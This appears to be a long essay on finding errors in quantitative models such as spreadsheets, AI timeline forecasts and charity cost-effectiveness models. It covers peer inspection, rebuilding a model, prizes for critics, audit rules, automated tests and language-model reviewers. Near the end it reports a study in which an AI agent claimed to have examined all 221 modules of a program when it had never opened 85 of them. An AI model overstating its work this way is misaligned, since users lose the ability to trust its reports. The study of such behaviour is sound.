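| Undergraduates in fours | 11 | 1.9% | 64% |
| MBA students | 49 | 1.0% | 57% |

The two-thirds improvement is the fall in the share of wrong cells from 5.6% to 1.9%. Pairs had about a third fewer wrong cells than individuals, but with only 23 pairs the difference was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence that working in pairs doesn't help with building a model, and no evidence about reviewing one. Myers's result gives the members of a two-person team more reason to check each other's work.

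The MBA students had a lower error rate than the groups of four. Spreadsheet experience can't be the main reason, because the 16 most experienced MBA students had an error rate of 0.9%, hardly better than the rest. The MBA students may have understood the business problem better, since the undergraduate sample excluded accounting and finance majors. If so, a reviewer who knows the subject may be more useful than an extra reviewer who doesn't.

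Working in groups helped most with omissions, which lone readers rarely catch, and with logic errors that were easy to prove once someone pointed them out. It helped little with logic errors that were hard to prove, because whoever noticed one had trouble convincing the others. Typing mistakes often went unnoticed because they took only a moment to make, while the other members were looking away.

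A later experiment, Panko and Halverson's (2001) *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, found a larger effect, with groups of three making 78% fewer errors than individuals. The groups that worked together most smoothly, and whose members were most satisfied with how they got on, were more likely to make errors than the others. This may be a concern for small research teams whose members agree about most things.

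### Building the model twice

Programmers usually test software with inputs for which they know the right answer. That is hard to do with a model that calculates something nobody has calculated before, such as the year an AI will replace a company's coders. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any independent way to know the correct result. A second person can provide one by rebuilding the model without looking at the original formulas.

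Lukasik rebuilt two business spreadsheets in another language and, by comparing the versions, found errors in 2.2% of the cells in one and 2.5% in the other. According to Rittweger and Langan's summary of the audits, one of the models overstated an investment by 16%.

Someone who rebuilt the summer course model from its written description alone would get a value of $10 per dollar, while the original, with its broken cost formula, gives $20. Because the results differ, the two builders can compare their rows until they find out why, even if no one had noticed an odd cell. Someone reading the original alone might miss the error because the formula looks plausible.

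Rebuilding a model is also a good way to find reporting errors, because someone working from a write-up that misdescribes the model will get a different result. The AI 2027 write-up gave no equation for its superexponential curve, so anyone rebuilding that model would have had to ask for one. Other researchers found the bad constants in the Chinchilla scaling law when they refitted the equation.

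A rebuild based on the original description repeats any mistakes in that description. Both versions of the summer course model would credit the course with all ten researchers, including the six who would have entered the field anyway. To find that kind of mistake, the second builder has to start from the question and decide independently what the model should contain. The two results will then differ for legitimate reasons as well as because of errors, so the comparison is harder to interpret. Both builders can also make the same mistake, particularly if they share sources or have discussed the problem.

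There is no good estimate of how many errors rebuilding finds compared with reading. Powell and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no study had compared different ways of auditing working spreadsheets. The examples show that rebuilding can find serious errors, but not that it finds more errors than reading in the same amount of time.

### Prizes for critics

In 2022 GiveWell invited the public to criticise its cost-effectiveness models through the Change Our Mind Contest, which drew 49 entries. It awarded $20,000 each to two entries, $5,000 each to eight, and $500 each to the other 39. It also paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose earlier criticism of the deworming model had helped inspire the contest, bringing the total to $119,500.

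One of GiveWell's researchers read every entry and sorted the criticisms into 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell expected some of them to move money between programmes, but not to add or remove any recommended charity. One winning entry, on water treatment, was likely to change the estimate for that programme by 5% to 10%. It also pointed out a probable calculation error that had only a small effect. The other winning entry, by Noah Haber, argued that GiveWell's neglect of uncertainty exposed it to the optimizer's curse. GiveWell took the argument seriously but could not yet tell how much difference it would make.

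The largest effect that GiveWell reported came from the institute's criticism. GiveWell expected it to lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 10% to 30%, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. Even $2 million is far more than the contest cost, but the criticism predated the contest, so the prize did not prompt it.

Many critics lost time because GiveWell had presented its models poorly or had not yet published a fix. Some didn't see that GiveWell had already made the changes they proposed, because the calculation was in another spreadsheet or a parameter had an unclear name. Several thought that GiveWell had forgotten indirect deaths from malaria in its model of the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell said they had found a weak point but not the precise problem, which it already knew about and had fixed in an unpublished version.

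GiveWell has better evidence about a review it carried out itself. In 2023 it red teamed the case for its four top charities, meaning that reviewers deliberately argued against it. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) estimates that fixing these led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to withhold about $20 million that it would have granted. Together these sums equal about a sixth of the roughly $340 million it granted to those programmes.

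The biggest change came from using several sources for the burden of disease instead of one, an improvement to the inputs that a cell-by-cell inspection would not have led to. The dollar figures are GiveWell's own rough estimates, and they show that the review changed its decisions, not that the new grants did more good. Still, few organisations have gone back to measure whether a review changed their decisions.

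### Many readers, but few for the calculation

Many dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, commented on drafts of the *AI 2027* story before the AI Futures Project published it. The team sent the write-up of its timeline model to everyone who received the later drafts, but believes that almost none of them looked at it. The team estimates that the timeline model received about 5% as much effort as the story.

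The team did ask a few people, most notably the professional forecasters at FutureSearch, to review the timeline forecast specifically. It mainly wanted them to estimate parameters and did not ask them to criticize the model's structure. They formed some opinions about the structure anyway, and preferred the method based on benchmarks and gaps. None of the reviewers raised the problems that titotal published two months after the release.

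The team has not said how many outsiders examined the code before publication. Almost nobody read the write-up, so the number was probably very small and may have been zero. A careful reader could have read the program, which was about 300 lines long, in an afternoon.

The division of effort is understandable, because the team saw the story as the main product and used the model mostly to check that 2027 was plausible. But the date drew the most interest from readers, and the model supporting it had received the least review. Having many people comment on a draft is little evidence that its numbers are reliable unless some of them have agreed to check the calculation.

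The $500 that the AI Futures Project later paid titotal was tiny compared with the work involved, and it probably explains little of titotal's motivation. We can't tell from one payment whether bounties attract reviewers, but GiveWell's contest suggests that telling reviewers where to look helps. GiveWell pointed entrants to six analyses, and each received at least two entries. An AI forecasting group could likewise offer a prize for finding errors in a named part of its program before it publishes the result.

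### Government and bank rules

In October 2012 the British government cancelled its competition for the West Coast rail franchise, partly because officials had miscalculated the financial backing that bidders had to provide. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then led a review of the models that government departments rely on. The review, published in 2013, recommended that every critical model have a named senior owner responsible for making sure people check it properly.

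The Treasury followed this in 2015 with the *Aqua Book*, a guide to producing reliable analysis. It distinguishes between the person who commissions a model, the analyst who builds it and the person who checks it, and calls for more checking when more is at stake. US bank regulators had issued similar guidance in 2011. They asked banks to subject models to "effective challenge", criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

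These rules address weaknesses in AI modelling. An assigned checker would have closed the gap in the AI 2027 review, and reviewers with influence can stop a team from recording criticism without acting on it. But none of the three documents measures how many errors its rules prevent.

The available figures on compliance with audit rules are discouraging, though old. Galletta and Hufnagel surveyed 107 managers of company information systems in 1992, according to Rittweger and Langan. Only 15% had rules requiring someone to audit programs built by ordinary staff, and another 34% had guidelines. Staff fully complied with these rules or guidelines 10% of the time and completely ignored them 41% of the time. The managers could report only on programs they knew about.

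Rules about how to build a spreadsheet have little evidence behind them either. Many guides, for example, advise putting all inputs in a single section. In an unpublished comparison, Panko found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets with such a section and those without one. He suspects a separate section can even make inspection harder, because the reader must keep moving between the formulas and their inputs. The consulting firm whose five spreadsheets had no confirmed errors stood out for its culture, but nobody has tested which of its habits were responsible for that result.

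### What two or three people can afford

Panko thinks companies should spend 25% to 40% of their development time on testing, which is roughly three to five weeks of a three-month project by one modeller. Few forecasters or grantmakers are likely to spend that long, and Panko reports that spreadsheet developers tend to call such figures crazy when they hear them. But Microsoft's software teams have spent 40% to 60% of their time on testing.

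A basic inspection of a small model takes much less time. At 100 to 150 lines an hour, one person can read a 300-line program in two or three hours, with breaks. If two people read it separately, and both meet with the author for an hour before and an hour after, the inspection takes 10 to 12 person-hours. Inspecting a grant model with ten formulas might take an hour or two.

Two such readers could easily have missed the bug in the AI 2027 program. If each had a 20% to 40% chance of finding it, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would find it was 36% to 64%. The true chance may have been lower because the written description seemed to match the faulty code. A small team should therefore not spend all its review time on reading. Rebuilding the central calculation from a plain statement of what it should do would have been more likely to expose this bug, because the intended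 formula gave a visibly different speed-up halfway through the simulation.

Omissions are easiest to look for before anyone writes a formula. Panko recommends inspecting the requirements and design in the same way as the finished program. Someone building a cost-effectiveness model could send a one-page list of the planned steps and inputs to a person who knows the subject and ask what is missing. A reviewer who sees only the finished spreadsheet is more likely to think about the rows it contains than about the ones it lacks.

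A simple way to catch typing errors in the inputs is to have two people enter the values from the sources in separate blocks, with a formula that marks any differences. Two people are unlikely to mistype the same number in the same way, though this won't help if the source itself is wrong.

A team that can't do all of this for every model has to choose which ones to check most closely. The British tax agency had thousands of spreadsheets to check, so it used inspectors working alone with software and concentrated on the riskier files. A funder could reserve separate readers and a rebuild for the few models that might affect how millions of dollars are spent. At least one reviewer of those models should come from outside the team, because colleagues who have worked together for months may all overlook the same missing step.

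## Automated checks: tests, audit software and language models

Some checks don't need a second person to read the model. A modeller can enter unusual values and look at the results, run software that flags suspicious formulas, or ask a language model to review the file. Most of these take minutes, so even a team of two can use them, though somebody still has to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

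### Five tests on the summer course model

Setting an input to an extreme value can expose a formula that ignores the input or reacts to it absurdly. In the invented summer course model, the broken cost formula leaves out the stipends, so the model returns 20 instead of 10. If stipends rise to $1 billion, the value per dollar should fall almost to zero, but the broken model still returns 20. The tester only needs to know which way the answer should move. The 15-nanosecond starting horizon was a test of this kind on the AI 2027 model. Such tests can't show that an ordinary-looking input, such as the 20% share, is wrong.

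A known-answer test uses inputs simple enough to work out by hand. One student who is certain to enter the field, stays for a year and costs $100,000 in stipends should give exactly 1. The broken model divides by zero. But if the tester puts the $100,000 in the staff row instead, the model returns 1 and passes. So the test exposes implementation errors only in the cells it uses. It can't expose a structural error if the hand calculation has the same gap. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, add that a spreadsheet with many inputs has too many combinations to test every one.

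A unit check follows the units through each formula. In the course model, multiplying people by years per person gives researcher-years, multiplying by dollars per researcher-year gives dollars, and dividing by the cost gives a number without units. If someone enters career lengths in months, the units no longer cancel. A unit check would probably have caught Rethink Priorities' shrimp error, where one formula missed a conversion from years to hours. It can't catch the missing stipends, because the sum of staff and venue costs is still in dollars. *Auditing spreadsheets* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2007 trial in which a program called UCheck helped people correct unit errors, though the trial used only spreadsheets that students had built.

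A backcast can also test a grant model if someone has recorded past outcomes. If the charity traces all 50 of last year's students and finds only five (10%) in the field, the model's 20% share is wrong. The failed backcast of the AI 2027 model led to the discovery of a coding bug. Backcasts can expose wrong inputs, implementation errors and some structural errors, but not faults that matter only in the future. Passing one proves little if the modeller chose the inputs to fit the same past.

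Comparing the write-up's parameter table with the code exposes only reporting errors, since a wrong value can appear in both places. A modeller can avoid many reporting errors by having the program generate the table.

None of the five tests would detect that the model lacks a row for students who would have entered the field anyway. Trying to write a test for an extreme case might reveal the omission. If all ten graduates would have become researchers without the course, the answer should be zero, but the model has no cell for the number who would have done so.

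Powell and colleagues found few errors in business spreadsheets by varying the inputs, though they had expected the method to work well. One reason was that auditors often couldn't tell inputs and outputs from other numbers. Timeline and grant models usually list their parameters and lead to one main result, so the method should work better on them.

### What audit software flags

Audit software looks for irregular patterns in formulas. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir, 2002) tests a tool that groups similar formulas, so that a number typed into a column of formulas stands out. A computer science student with little bookkeeping experience used it in the audit of three industrial workbooks mentioned earlier, where few of the errors gave a wrong number. The student spent ten weeks on the 78 sheets and found 109 classes of error,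 counting all copies of a mistake as one class. In two thirds of the affected cells, someone had put a number where a formula belonged, which may do no harm until an input changes.

Clermont and colleagues write that the grouping left only every fifth formula to check in detail. Their tables show 1,859 groups for 36,429 formulas, or about one in twenty. They seem to have misread the ratio of groups to formulas, 5.1%, as 5.1 formulas per group. The tool would save less work on a grant model with few copied formulas. The trial had no independent count of the errors, so it can't show how many the student missed.

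Powell and colleagues audited 50 business spreadsheets with Spreadsheet Professional, a program that maps each sheet's formulas and runs 25 automatic tests. The tests raised 62,719 flags, 90% of them on cells without an error, and missed 64% of the wrong cells. The maps led the auditors to 44% of the separate mistakes, with few false alarms, and the automatic tests led them to another 34%. They found another 18% by reading the remaining formulas, but they did this last, when there were fewer mistakes left to find.

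The automatic flags did much worse on the natural mistakes that Aurigemma and Panko studied. Their 44 spreadsheets, in which business students had projected a company's income from a written description, contained 97 errors. Other students, each reading one spreadsheet, found 54 of them. Five more students, who already knew where the errors were, ran Spreadsheet Professional and Excel's own error checker on the same files and judged whether the software had usefully flagged each error. Across two programs and five judges, they recorded five useful flags out of a possible 970.

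The published detection rates, 0.5% for software and 56% for people, exaggerate the gap because the software's rate counts every error ten times. Still, the programs raised only five flags, so they helped find at most five of the 97 errors.

About 84% of these errors were planning errors, where the student had the wrong calculation in mind before typing, so the formula could still look regular. Aurigemma and Panko did not test the program's maps, which had been its most useful feature in Powell's audit. Software had done much better in earlier trials with planted errors, flagging up to 84% in one trial, but people who plant errors tend to choose simple ones. In Anderson's experiment, tools flagged a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people, but they flagged an omitted variable only 18% of the time, compared with 58% for people.

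Finding wrong inputs takes a different approach. *CheckCell* (2014) describes a program that uses statistics to look for likely errors in a spreadsheet's data. The program is little help with a single guessed parameter, because there are no similar values to compare it with.

A check that finds no problems can also stop people from looking further. Schalkwijk and colleagues presented PerfectXL, a tool Hermans's company was developing, to eight auditors at one Dutch firm. One auditor said, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." Five of the eight liked the tool's maps, but only three were positive about its risk flags.

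### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read both the write-up and the formulas, so it can look for faults in the reasoning that ordinary audit software can't detect. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, changing some statements and deleting others. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 real errors from maths and computer science papers that had needed corrections or retractions. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), language models compared written instructions for data analysis with the programs meant to follow them, a task much like comparing a parameter table with code. One program, for example, adjusted for sex, which the instructions didn't mention.

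| Errors to find | Found by one model | Found by a combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted in psychology papers | 71 (best system) | 93 (all systems pooled) |
| 29 real ones in maths and computer science papers | 16 | 26 (Google's full tool) |
| 24 that experts had found in instructions and code | 13 (best model) | 20 (five models pooled) |

Pooling results from different models helps because they miss different errors. Litvak found that running the same model three times added nothing. Google's tool uses one model repeatedly, but it divides the paper into parts, spends more computing power on the difficult ones and checks its findings with web searches.

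The seven errors that no system found in the psychology papers were all deletions. For instance, a statement that all measures and exclusions were reported had been removed from one paper. A missing row in a grant model is the same kind of omission.

False alarms are harder to measure. Litvak didn't count them, but the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may be right, since the original papers had flaws too. If each comment takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than four hours per paper, although the review itself cost about 30 cents. When Google surveyed authors who had tried its tool before submitting to two conferences, 56% at one and 65% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that language models missed about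 40% of known errors in maths papers even after eight tries, and raised several flags per paper that matched no known error. Some of those flags may also have been right, because the known errors included only mistakes that the papers' authors had disclosed.

Language models seem to raise fewer false alarms when asked specific questions. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge spreadsheets against a fixed list of criteria and compared its judgments with experts'. The model wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a spreadsheet met and missed 11% of the violations. A modeller might therefore do better to ask whether every cost row enters the total than to ask for a list of errors, although specific questions cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

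Language models handle small spreadsheets better than large ones. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly answered an average of 86% of questions on the easiest file but only 49% on the largest. The faulty workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) averaged 21 sheets, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired only 12% of them. It corrected about half of the affected cells on average, but a workbook with even one wrong cell counted as a failure. Many grant models are much smaller than these workbooks.

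Those repair scores date from March 2026, and newer systems read workbooks much better. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 AI systems on 70 requests about whole workbooks and data files. An answer passed only if it met all of an expert's criteria. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38% of the time, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests came from work in which AI had already failed, so these scores probably understate how well the systems handle ordinary files.

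Users also need to check how much of a file the AI has read. In one example from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent reviewing a program reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had never opened 85 of them, and it flagged two of the four planted defects.

Running a test can reveal errors that a language model misses when reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests mathematical statements that have been translated into a form a computer can check. In one collection, a numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and all 41 had real defects.

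Language models have caught faults more fundamental than a wrong formula. Google's tool rejected a false claim in a maths paper that a single call to a language model had accepted, and built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The computer scientist Vijay Vazirani said the tool had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm, which he fixed before submitting the paper. These are the closest examples in the tests to structural errors.

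But while a reader can often refute a proof by logic alone, a forecast can be consistent and still describe the world wrongly, as the AI 2027 model did by assuming that software progress doesn't get harder. These tests used research papers, software and business workbooks, not timeline programs or grant models, so they don't show how often a language model would flag such an assumption.

### Models that AI systems build

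AI systems also make mistakes when they build quantitative models, though they handle simple jobs well. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, asked roughly 20 language models to price a job to build a wall, and 16 got it right. Poeltl and colleagues gave 20 AI agents a much harder test, which was to build 101 financial models from written instructions. The longest would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. The best agent got every answer right on 59% of tasks of medium or greater difficulty, and on 45% of the hard ones. This standard is strict, since one task has 130 answers. The researchers give no human results for comparison.

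Misread instructions caused 44% of the failures, as when an agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month. A lack of professional judgment caused another 28%, and implementation errors only 11%. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of failures. As with the students' planning errors, the formulas in these cases may do exactly what their builder intended, so software that looks for irregular formulas will probably miss most of these errors.

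The agents' own checks were often weak. One agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large. Another set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, a check that could not fail because an average always lies in that range. In dozens of workbooks, the overall error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken.

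A small team could still have an AI system do the independent rebuild from the written plan, without seeing the file. This is inexpensive, but if the two versions disagree, the AI's may well be wrong. Agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, especially if AI built both, because both builders can misread the same sentence in the same way. In one of the financial tasks, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million instead of the requested cash movement, which was 26.4 million.
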